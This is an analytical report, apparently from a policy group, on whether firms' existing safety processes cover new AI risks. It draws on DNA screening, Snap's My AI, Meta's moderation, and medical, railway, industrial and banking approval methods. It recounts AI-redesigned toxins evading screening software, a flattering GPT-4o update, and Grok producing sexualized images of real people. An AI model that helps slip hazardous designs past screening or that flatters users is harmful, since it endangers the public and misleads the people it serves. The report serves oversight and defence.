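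Frequent revision can be a good sign, since models are changing quickly, but it makes a claim of compliance harder to interpret. In May Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and its rules on when a model needs its own risk analysis. Two models released a few weeks apart could both have complied with "the policy" while meeting different requirements. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can check which version applied to each release.

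## Where did existing processes adapt, and what made them change?

Firms can often repair a safety process that AI has weakened. In one well-documented case, researchers found a gap in software that screens DNA orders, and the software's makers closed it. The researchers had been looking for the gap, rather than investigating an attack. Other processes needed little change, or changed only after a regulator or review body intervened.

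### DNA orders and redesigned toxins

A scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA for it from a company, which makes and ships it within days. Because some proteins are toxins or help viruses infect people, many companies first run each order through screening software. The software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous proteins and flags close matches for review. Like the hash matching that platforms use on images, it detects similarity to known examples without predicting what a protein would do.

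Researchers use AI protein-design tools to develop medicines. These tools can rewrite a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its structure, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. In fall 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether reworded toxins would get past the screening at DNA companies. They started with variants of one poison, ricin, and the filters at two leading companies missed them.

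Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues then recruited screening companies and biosecurity specialists for a larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23 percent of the variants.

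The software makers then updated their tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives an average detection rate of 97 percent after the update, but only for variants that computer models rated more likely to keep working. Ticong gives an average of 72 percent, which appears to cover all the variants.

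The 97 percent figure matters more if the computer models are right, since a toxin that doesn't work isn't dangerous. But the team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows which variants would have worked. If the models wrongly predicted that some working variants would fail, the patched tools miss more than 3 percent of the dangerous designs. A later laboratory study using harmless proteins was fairly reassuring. It suggested that the AI tools it tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both keeps working and escapes the patched software.

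An ordinary test would not have found this problem. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which every screening tool identified more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences. That test used baseline sequences, so a company could have truthfully cited a high score as evidence that it caught the risk it had always screened for, even if its tool missed most redesigned toxins.

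The team borrowed its repair method from software security. It treated the gap as a "zero day", a flaw unknown to the defenders, and consulted Microsoft's security staff on how to handle one. It disclosed the flaw only to people who could help, and developed the patches before publishing. The patching took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The most sensitive data are still available only on request, through a biosecurity organization that decides who may see them.

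This problem was easier to fix than most that firms face with AI. The researchers knew which of their test sequences came from toxins, so they could measure what each tool caught before and after the update. They also had to persuade only a few software makers.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers published a harder test of the four patched tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that the patched tools are effective against widely used design software.

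But all four tools still depend on resemblance, and they caught fewer redesigned proteins as the designs became less like the originals. The researchers expect these tools to become ineffective if AI can design working toxins that look very little like known ones, which they think today's design software largely cannot do. They want new tools that predict what a protein does, but none is ready for use.

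The patches also help only when DNA suppliers screen their orders, and Ticong notes that some don't. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks US lawmakers to require screening. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two DNA companies in the first test, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, so nobody can measure how many real attacks the patches have stopped.

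### Investigating accounts that misuse AI

Some processes carry over to AI with little change. The clearest example is Meta's search for covert influence campaigns during the 2024 elections, which relied on how accounts behaved rather than who or what wrote their posts. OpenAI runs similar investigations into people who misuse its models.

The same approach should work against much AI-assisted fraud. A scammer who uses chatbots to write to hundreds of people still has to run many accounts and collect the money somewhere, and investigators can look for both. An AI developer may also see an operation earlier than a social network does, because the scammer has to generate the messages before sending them.

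But firms can publish only the operations they caught. A firm that shut down 40 operations in a year would report 40 whether 50 had been active or 400. If the number rises to 60 the next year, either the investigators have improved or there are more operations to find. The published cases also probably involve the more careless operators, so they may be a poor guide to how skilled ones use AI.

### Snap's risk assessment for My AI

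Snap launched its chatbot, My AI, in February 2023. The company rewrote its privacy assessment of My AI after the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, threatened to stop the chatbot from operating in Britain.

Snap handled personal information differently in My AI than in ordinary messages between friends. It sent each question to OpenAI, whose model wrote the answer. It also sent the user's earlier questions, whether their stated age was between 13 and 17, and their current city if they had shared their location. If a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, Snap passed it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement to include in the reply.

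In the regulator's provisional view, Snap did not adequately explain in its first four assessments how it used people's information for advertising. Snap also did not properly assess the risks of marketing to teenagers through the chatbot or of handling sensitive information on a large scale. It had removed a warning in the app against telling My AI anything confidential, and did not explain why in the assessments.

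The ICO had to use its formal powers to see these documents. Snap had asked for a meeting in March 2023, but it took place on 20 April, the day after My AI became available to every UK user. When the ICO informally asked for the assessment, Snap preferred not to share it, calling it a "live document" that was still changing. The ICO issued a legal demand in May, opened an investigation in June and, on 6 October, proposed ordering Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment.

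Snap delivered the fifth version 47 days later. It described each step of the data flow in much more detail, discussed how generative AI differed from what Snap had done before, and assessed the risks to teenagers separately. It also explained how far Snap expected each safeguard to reduce the risk. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without taking enforcement action. In its closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), it told other firms to deal with such risks before they bring generative AI products to market.

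The ICO pointed out that nobody had corrected Snap's mistaken rating of the risk to teenagers in four versions of a process Snap called "rigorous". Snap said its staff had carried the mistake forward from each version to the next, which is probably why it went uncorrected. Reviewing a document several times gives little protection if each reviewer starts from the previous answer.

The outcome is good evidence that Snap's written assessment improved, but weaker evidence that My AI became safer, because the ICO judged whether the assessment met the legal requirements and made no findings about Snap's wider handling of data. Snap also told the ICO in February 2024 that it had changed its privacy policy, its tools for parents, and the notice people see when they first use My AI. Court documents later showed that very few teenagers had enrolled in the main parental tool.

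### Meta's rule against "photoshop"

Meta's rules on sexual images took longer to change, and its Oversight Board thinks the work is unfinished. In July 2024 the Board ruled on two AI-generated nude images, one resembling a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. Both broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) explains why the Board considered the rule a poor fit.

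The Board thought "photoshop" was too narrow because people commonly use the word for editing an image by hand, whereas a generative model can alter a picture automatically or create a new one. The Board also wanted Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", since the lack of consent is what makes these images harmful.

Meta had put the rule in its policy on bullying and harassment, but many people post such images to attract followers or make money. An Indian charity that helps victims get these images taken down told the Board that it had never heard of the rule. It had been reporting the images under other policies.

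However, the Indian woman's image probably stayed online because nobody reviewed it, not because of the wording. A user reported the image, but nobody at Meta looked at the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The system also closed the user's appeal. Meta's staff looked at the image only because the Board had taken up the case, and Meta then immediately agreed that it broke the existing rule.

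Meta removed the American woman's image without anyone reporting it. Its staff had already removed an identical image and added it to a bank of banned images, so software recognized the copy. They had added it partly because the news media were covering such images of her. The Indian woman received no similar coverage, and Meta added her image to the bank only after the Board asked why it hadn't. A private person is even less likely to attract the press coverage Meta relied on.

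In May 2024, while the Board was still considering the two cases, Meta clarified that its nudity rules apply to all photorealistic images and told reviewers to assume an image is photorealistic if they can't tell. This was sensible because reviewers no longer have to decide how someone made a picture before removing it. In October 2025, 15 months after the Board's decision, Meta added AI-generated imagery to its rule on non-consensual intimate images.

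Meta says this second change carried out the Oversight Board's advice to move the "photoshop" rule out of its bullying policy. The Board disagrees and calls the advice "reframed". Meta does not expect to replace "derogatory" as the Board asked. It also hasn't adopted the Board's most important proposal, to treat AI manipulation as a sign that the person did not consent. Without that proposal in place, Meta left up the 2025 Instagram video of a woman adjusting her dress until the Board overruled it in 2026.

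Meta is reasonably concerned about removing images that people made and shared willingly, and the Board accepted in 2024 that its proposal would sometimes have this effect. The Board decided against asking Meta to presume that all intimate images are non-consensual, because Meta's automated tools could not apply that presumption without removing a lot of permitted content.

But adding AI to several old rules has made them hard to apply together. Meta told the Board that the woman in the Instagram video was "near nude" under its rule on intimate images, but not under its rules on nudity or bullying. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that such a video involves two separate harms, the sexual image and the impersonation, and that Meta needs a response to each.

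The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being told about them, and India requires removal within 24 hours. In the Indian woman's case, Meta closed her report after 48 hours without anyone having read it. Meta has also created a special reporting form with a category for deepfakes, but when the Board ruled in 2026, only people in Texas and Florida could use it. Meta said it was extending the form to the rest of the United States.

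### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's handling of scam advertisements is a less encouraging case. The European Commission said in its preliminary finding of December 3, 2026 that millions of these ads were shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to suggest that those figures had profited from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent website that might ask for their payment details.

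Investment scams and false celebrity endorsements are not new, and the Commission alleges that Meta failed to learn from its experience with scam ads. It says Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI impersonation, and did not adapt its systems to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in large numbers, often automatically. It also says users who recognized a scam had no adequate way to report it.

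Meta has a rule against using a famous person's image to defraud people. It told the Oversight Board that it enforces this rule on posts "on escalation", which generally means after a case reaches specialist staff. That would be a slow way to stop mass-produced scam ads, although Meta may review ads differently. With ads, unlike most posts, Meta can also check who the advertiser is before accepting their money. The Commission suggests doing this, training reviewers to recognize scams, and exchanging warnings with banks.

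Meta "firmly" rejected the Commission's findings and said that it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to an Associated Press story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can point to improvements, such as a newer AI system that stops scam attempts its review teams had missed. But the Commission could still be right, because a firm can stop many scams while many others get through. To answer the Commission, Meta would need to show that people now see fewer scam ads.

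The Commission started from Meta's reports and from complaints that reached it through the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities. BEUC, the European consumer organization, says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams* (2026) that it gave the Commission evidence and asked it to speed up the investigation.

### What the five cases have in common

| Case | What prompted change | How long it took | What changed | Evidence that it worked |
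|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Researchers tested it with AI-redesigned toxins | 10 months to patch | Screening software | 97% average detection of the variants judged more likely to work |
| Investigations of covert accounts | Influence campaigns began using AI | No major change reported | Little, because investigators look at behavior | Operations caught, but no count of those missed |
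| Snap's My AI | The ICO proposed an order to stop | 47 days after the proposal, nearly 9 months after launch | A fuller risk assessment | The ICO accepted the assessment, but did not measure harm |
| Meta's image rules | An Oversight Board decision | 15 months to add AI images to the rule on intimate images | Wording of the rules | None published, and Meta left up a similar video |
| Meta's scam ads | Complaints and an EU investigation | Still disputed after more than two and a half years | New AI detection, which the Commission may not consider enough | Scams stopped, but no count of those people still see |

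In the DNA, Snap and Meta image cases, people who did not run the process found the fault. X restricted Grok only after Grok's public replies had drawn wide attention. OpenAI is a partial exception, because before the Tumbler Ridge attack it had begun consulting experts about its threshold for calling the police.

Five cases are too few, and the tasks involved too different, to show that outside pressure makes firms adapt quickly. Snap had to rewrite a document, and the DNA companies had to update software that handles a narrow task. Meta has to apply its rules to an enormous number of posts and ads, so it might have been slower under any amount of pressure.

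The cases are also not a representative sample. Three of the five involve Meta, which attracts unusual scrutiny and has a board that publishes the company's mistakes. The DNA researchers published their study once the patches were ready, and they would have had good reason to keep the gap secret if nobody had been able to fix it. Regulators tend to investigate firms they already suspect. So we can't use these cases to estimate how often existing processes adapt to AI, or how long a typical firm takes.

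The five cases show that existing processes can adapt, and that a firm can change a process without demonstrating that the new version works. Only DNA screening has a published estimate of how much the repaired process misses. The researchers could estimate this because they made the test material themselves and didn't have to wait for someone to misuse the technology.

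## How do other industries test a claim that an old approval covers a new product?

A firm without a direct measurement of its safeguards often argues that a new product is much like one that has already proved acceptable. Makers of medical devices, trains and industrial controls have used this argument for decades, and their regulators and standards bodies have written criteria for when it is good enough. US bank regulators, by contrast, recently left generative AI out of their new guidance on models.

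### Medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device must normally prove that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Many other devices reach the market by a shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains how reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration decide:

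1. They check that the predicate qualifies. It can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when the present system began, or one that came through the 510(k) route itself.
2. They compare the intended uses. Treating a different disease or group of patients doesn't always count as a new use. It does if the change could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that a comparison can't settle.
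3. They compare the technology. If the use is the same and there is no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, the device is substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology has changed significantly, they decide whether the change raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the comparison is over.
5. If it doesn't, the maker must supply evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This sometimes includes data from patients.

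The FDA separates devices that need more testing from devices for which comparison with an older product is the wrong test. If a device fails the comparison because it has a new use or raises a different safety question, it goes into the highest-risk class. Its maker must seek full approval or, if eligible, use a separate route for new kinds of device. A maker that only lacks good enough data can submit more and try again.

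AI firms could use the same distinction. Google's AI Overviews have much the same purpose as the search snippets Google compared them to, but only the overviews raise the question of whether a model has introduced its own errors. By the FDA's logic, Google would need evidence on that question however similar the two features were.

The main criticism of the 510(k) route is that small differences can add up. Once the FDA clears a device, another maker can use it as the predicate for a new device, which can then serve as a predicate for the next. Each maker compares its product with its predicate, and nobody has to compare the newest device with the oldest. The oldest may have been on sale before the system existed and never gone through a modern review.

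RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, wrote that failing to appreciate the differences between successive versions of a device can have "disastrous effects on patients", and gave metal-on-metal hip implants as an example. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such hip back through dozens of earlier devices, including old designs that surgeons had largely abandoned. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route could not ensure that devices were safe and effective, and that the government should replace it.

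Defenders reply that most new devices are modest improvements on old ones. If a company makes a familiar needle slightly longer, a full clinical trial would cost a lot and teach doctors little. The FDA also demands more evidence as the differences grow, and it relies on its own earlier judgment of the predicate. It has since promised to strengthen the route and has issued draft guidance on when a maker should provide clinical data.

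This is a good defense of a single comparison between two similar devices, but a weaker one of a long chain of comparisons, because a reviewer can judge every step correctly and still not notice how much the latest device differs from the first.

Generative AI fits this route awkwardly. Suppose existing software measures a tumor in a scan, and a rival product uses a generative model to measure the tumor and draft the radiologist's report. The draft might describe a second tumor that isn't there. The older software could get a measurement wrong, but it could not add an invented finding to a report, so a reviewer could reasonably decide that the new product raises a different safety question. In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should oversee devices built on generative AI.

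Updates are another difficulty. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the maker can carry them out without a new application. This suits changes the maker can describe and test in advance, such as retraining a model on more scans. It is harder to use if the maker rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer, because the developer may replace the model for its own reasons.

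### Railways

The EU has a common method for deciding whether a change to a railway needs a full safety assessment. The change can be technical, such as new signaling equipment, or a reorganization that affects how staff run or maintain trains. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the company making the change first considers whether it affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule determines whether the change is significant, the company decides using expert judgment and six criteria.

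The regulation applies only to railways, but its criteria are general enough to try on an AI product. The right-hand column applies them to X's decision in December 2025 to open Grok's image editing to all its users.

| Criterion | What the company considers | Grok's image editing on X |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The credible worst case, allowing for outside safeguards | Sexual images of real children |
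| Novelty | What is new to the industry or to the company | Any user could alter a stranger's photo in a public reply |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Users could combine any photo with any request |
| Monitoring | Whether it can watch the change in use and step in | Fairly easy, because the replies were public |
| Reversibility | Whether it can return to the old system | X could switch the tool off, but not recall copied images |
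| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant | xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website that August |

The regulation has no formula for combining the criteria, so two experts could disagree about a borderline case. X's change doesn't look borderline. Two of the criteria are partly in its favor, but the worst case is so serious that a railway company would have struggled to justify skipping the full assessment.

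Additionality addresses the problem of long chains. The company must add up all the safety-related changes to the same part of the system since its last full assessment, or since the regulation took effect if that was later. Ten small changes can therefore amount to a significant one, even if the tenth is no bigger than the others.

If a change isn't significant, the company only has to record its reasons. If the change is significant, the company lists the hazards it can reasonably foresee and shows that it has controlled each one in at least one of three ways.

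A company changing a system can follow a recognized code of practice relevant to the hazard, compare the changed system with a similar one (a reference system), or estimate the risk explicitly by working out how often a failure would happen and how much harm it would do. Companies often use explicit estimates for complex or innovative changes. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the target is no more than one such failure in a billion operating hours.

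A reference system must meet four conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and similar connections to other systems.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
- It runs in a similar environment.

The requirement that the old system would still qualify for approval prevents a company from using an outdated approval to avoid a newer standard. The 510(k) route is looser because a device from before 1976 can be a predicate. The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's code for general-purpose AI is also looser because it can accept a model from before the code without a full assessment.

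A reference system is also evidence of safety only for the hazards it covers. Where the new system differs, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or add protection. A social media firm applying this rule could cite its record of using hash matching to detect copies of known abuse images, but it would need separate evidence for newly generated ones.

An independent assessor checks how the company applied the method and what it concluded. However, the company decides whether a change is significant, and the assessor may not tell it which of the three ways to use. The assessor can even be part of the same company if it is competent and independent enough. A company could therefore try to avoid scrutiny by calling a large change insignificant, but it would have to justify that decision in writing and summarize such decisions in its annual safety report.

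### Industrial software

Engineers who build safety systems for factories and chemical plants often want to reuse a component with a long record. They can sometimes argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that its history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, allows this argument for components with a clearly limited function. The history must come from the same version of the component, working under the same or very similar conditions. It must cover enough operation, and failures must have been reliably detected and reported.

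To calculate how much operation is needed, suppose that dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3/T. So after T hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/T.

To show a failure rate below one in 10 million hours, the engineer would need 30 million hours of operation without a failure. That would take a thousand machines running day and night almost three and a half years. For the railways' target of one in a billion hours, the same machines would need more than 340 years. A good record can support a modest safety claim, but the most demanding claims need other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

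Missing reports weaken the result further. If people report only a share r of the failures, then T hours without a report show only that the failure rate is below 3/(rT). If one failure in ten is reported, 30 million hours without a report show only that the rate is below one in a million per hour, which is ten times the limit under full reporting. If nobody knows the share, the lack of reports can't rule out any particular rate.

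The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, shows how an earlier product's record can mislead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier machines. One of them, the Therac-20, also had independent hardware that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection.

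In two of the accidents, an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly, and the software failed to register the change properly. Physicists later found the same fault in the Therac-20. On that machine it had blown fuses without overdosing anyone, so the faulty software had a clean safety record because of the hardware.

The reporting of failures was also poor. Therac-25 operators saw so many error messages that they became used to them. After the first of the two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the hospital's physicist asked whether there had been other overdoses. The manufacturer said it knew of none, although it had investigated a serious accident in Ontario the year before. Each hospital could therefore think that its accident was the only one.

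Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight because it reused software that had worked well under different conditions. On June 4, 1996, it veered off course and broke up less than a minute into the flight. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a navigation unit whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A number related to the rocket's sideways speed was too large for the space the software had set aside for it. Ariane 4 had never produced such a large number, but Ariane 5 gained sideways speed about five times as fast.

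The unit shut down, and its backup had just failed in the same way because it ran the same software. The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff, but engineers had kept it because Ariane 4 had needed it.

The Ariane 5 partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's flight path out of the unit's specification, and they simulated the unit instead of using the real one when they tested the whole guidance system. A ground test using the new flight path could have revealed the fault, while another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have made the software look safer without revealing it.

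### Banking

Banks use models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on controlling the risk that a model is wrong. The regulators expected banks to develop models carefully, validate them and oversee how staff used them. A bank can validate a lending model by comparing its predictions with whether borrowers later repaid.

When the regulators asked in 2021 about banks' use of AI, the industry replied that existing practice was enough. Bank Policy Institute (2021), a letter from a group that represents the leading US banks, called AI "just another technology" and said the 2011 guidance was flexible enough to cover AI's risks. The American Bankers Association told regulators that new rules were "not necessary or warranted to address AI", according to ABA Banking Journal (2021).

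This position was reasonable at the time. Banks mostly used AI for jobs such as detecting fraud, assessing borrowers and sorting complaints, and they could check many of the results later. The institute also limited its claim to the present, writing that its members did not "currently" believe AI posed unique risks that existing frameworks and guidance could not control. It invited regulators to keep discussing whether AI models needed different treatment.

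The industry's position became less consistent after generative AI arrived. In August 2024, the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Comments on the Uses, Opportunities and Risks of AI* (2024) still said that banks could apply their existing frameworks to AI and had done so effectively. The same day, the American Bankers Association and 21 state associations asked for updated guidance on model risk, as the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, bankers associations offer recommendations for AI policy, risk management* (2024) reported. By October 2025, the Bank Policy Institute was telling the White House that the 2011 guidance was ill-suited to modern AI, according to *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

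The institute may have changed its mind because AI had changed a great deal in those four years. But it had opposed extra burdens on AI throughout, and its complaint in 2025 was that outdated supervision discouraged innovation and delayed useful tools, including ones that detect fraud. An industry has reason to call a process adequate when the alternative is stricter rules, and outdated when the alternative might be lighter ones, so its opinion is poor evidence of how well the process works.

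On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance, presented in the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a chatbot's answer.

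A bank therefore can't cite the new guidance as proof that it has generative AI under control, but the exclusion doesn't let it ignore the risk. Roval AI, a company that writes about the guidance for banks using AI agents, quotes another sentence from it that tells banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. An opinion article in American Banker criticized this for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves.

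Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners could use their existing methods for AI. The OCC partly took this approach on November 4, when it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new name for AI.

According to the OCC (2026) framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. AI can introduce or increase risks that banks already manage, such as operational failures and bad lending decisions. Banks may classify each use by how much harm a failure could do, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

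The OCC keeps the existing categories of harm but suggests changing how banks check for them. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management may still be useful. But banks may need to adapt their checks to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question, or depend on a supplier that keeps updating them. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

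This position is more careful than either the banks' original claim or a demand for entirely new rules. But it is only advice to examiners, sets no enforceable standards, and is too new for anyone to know whether it will prevent failures.

### How far these methods fit AI

The device, railway and software methods all require a company to name the older product it relies on and to examine what has changed. Firms that claim their existing processes cover new AI risks often do neither. Under all three methods, if the comparison fails, the company must produce other evidence. US bank regulators in effect decided in advance that generative AI was too different for their general guidance on models to cover.

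These methods work best when a product stays the same long enough to build up a record. An AI developer may replace a model within months, or change its behavior without changing its name, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Heavy use partly makes up for this, since a popular chatbot can have more conversations in a day than a factory controller has working hours in its lifetime, but the record still applies only to the version that produced it.

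A chatbot's intended use and operating conditions are also hard to define. A hip implant has one purpose, whereas people use the same chatbot for homework, medical questions and companionship. A long record of helping with homework is little evidence of how it responds to someone in crisis. A firm can make comparison easier by limiting what the product is used for, as a bank does when it allows a model only to draft internal documents.

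Under-reporting is probably the most serious weakness. A train crash is hard to miss, and a patient with a failed hip usually goes back to a doctor. But harmful chatbot conversations are mostly private, and users may not recognize flattery or bad advice as a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations with no reports of a particular harm, and that users report only one case in 10,000. By the formula for missing reports, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 30,000 harmful conversations.

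AI firms have an advantage over most manufacturers because they often keep a record of what their product did. If it protected users' privacy, a firm could randomly sample conversations to estimate how often failures occur, as social media firms can with posts. It could also run the same tests on every new version before release, which would cost far less than launching another rocket.

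## What should a firm show before its claim is believed?

A railway company that relies on an older system's safety record has to list the hazards and show that the comparison holds for each one. Firms that say their existing processes cover a new AI product rarely offer anything so specific. The eight tests below would let an outsider judge such a claim. We developed them from the cases and methods in earlier sections, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

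1. The firm names the product and the risk.
2. It matches each way the harm could happen to a control, meaning a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe.
3. The assumptions behind each control still hold.
4. Someone has tested the controls on the new case.
5. The controls act early enough.
6. Staff and tools can handle the volume.
7. Someone can delay or stop the launch.
8. The firm has said what would make it reconsider.

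A firm can't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others. A filter that catches every harmful image is of little use if it runs a day after the images go out.

### What the firm is claiming

A firm should name the product, the harm and every place where people can use the product. "This filter checks every image Grok makes of a real person, on X and in the separate app" is specific enough to check, but "Our rules apply to AI content" is not. The firm should list every place because a safeguard may not cover them all. In January 2026, X restricted the @grok account, but people could still make sexualized images on Grok's own website. Similarly, Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filters against biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats.

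The firm should then list the ways the harm could happen and name the control for each. Someone who wants a sexual image of a child might upload a known file, upload a newly generated one, or ask the firm's own tool to make one. The firm should cover all of these routes and admit any gaps, because even a long list of controls fails if it leaves one out. In its 2025 risk report, X described 12 controls specific to CSAM, but none of them, as published, dealt with what Grok would generate on request.

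Every control also depends on assumptions. Hash matching needs a copy of a known file, and user reports need someone who sees the content and objects. To pass, a firm would write these assumptions down and check them against the new product. If they aren't written down, staff may not notice when one stops being true. Meta's rule on intimate images depended in practice on the woman in the Instagram video reporting it herself, and she had closed her account.

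X's newest control against non-consensual nudity has a similar weakness. In the year to June 2025, X connected its systems to StopNCII.org. The service lets people create hashes of their intimate images so that platforms can block copies, but no one can hash an image before Grok generates it.

### Whether the controls work

A firm should show results from testing the control on the new kind of material, under realistic conditions, including a count of what it missed. Strong results on older material are not enough. GPT-4o's perfect score on single requests for self-harm instructions, for example, was a poor guide to how it handled longer conversations.

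A firm can also measure the wrong kind of error. X monitors its automated tools by how often human reviewers agree with their decisions. This is a good way to find posts the tools wrongly flagged, but reviewers who check only flagged posts never see the violations the tools missed. X also searches manually for some high-priority violations, which could find some of the missed ones, but it published no estimate of how many still go undetected.

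The size of the test matters too. If 300 varied requests produce no harmful image, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for similar requests is below about 1 percent. A service that receives a million such requests could still have up to 10,000 failures.

To judge whether a control acts early enough, a firm needs to compare how long the control takes to work with how long the harm takes to occur. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update quickly for a software repair, but by then some users may have quit a job or stopped taking a medicine on the model's advice. A control acts early enough if it works before an image or reply reaches anyone, or if the harm develops slowly enough for later action to prevent most of it.

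Even a fast control can fail if it has to handle too much content. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X received more than 335,000 reports of illegal content through its EU reporting form. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made that many sexualized images in about 29 hours. The comparison is rough, because Grok's images went to users worldwide, many were probably legal, and most would never have been reported. But it gives an idea of how quickly a generator's output can exceed what a process that relies on people can handle.

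X holds weekly meetings to decide where it needs more reviewers. Grok could have made about 1.9 million sexualized images between two of those meetings. A firm could show that its existing process covers this risk by simulating a similar surge and measuring the review backlog. Stating how many moderators it employs would not be enough.

### Whether anyone can act on bad news

Tests are of little use if nobody can delay a launch because of them. A firm should show that a named person or group has written authority to delay a launch, and ideally provide a record of one they held back. OpenAI's managers could have held back the GPT-4o update, but they released it despite some testers' unease.

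X already gives its data protection officer this kind of authority. If a project poses a high risk to people's data protection rights, the officer must sign off on the assessment before launch. For other risks, X wrote that all products go through safety checks and that it assesses features likely to have a critical impact. It also has a compliance team that reviews the results of its risk assessments. But X doesn't say in the published report who could have stopped Grok's image editing.

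A firm should also decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. It might commit to switching off image editing if more than one in 10,000 sampled images sexualizes a real person. Promising to "continue to evaluate" a risk is not enough, because no result would oblige the firm to act. The European Commission's preliminary case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests that, without such a threshold, a firm can report the same risk year after year.

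### The tests applied to X and to DNA screening

The table below applies the tests to what X published in August 2025 about the risk that Grok later created, and to the screening of DNA orders for AI-redesigned toxins. "Not known" means the public record does not contain the answer.

| Test | X's 2025 report | DNA screening before repair | DNA screening after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and risk named | Partly: AI-made CSAM, but not Grok | Partly: known toxins, but not redesigned ones | Pass |
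| Each route has a control | Fail: none for images made by Grok | Fail: tools missed many redesigned toxins | Partly: some suppliers don't screen |
| Assumptions still hold | Fail: hash matching needs known images | Fail: redesigned toxins looked too different | Partly: holds for widely used design software |
| Tested on the new case | Not known | Fail until researchers tested it | Pass: 97% average detection of variants judged more likely to work |
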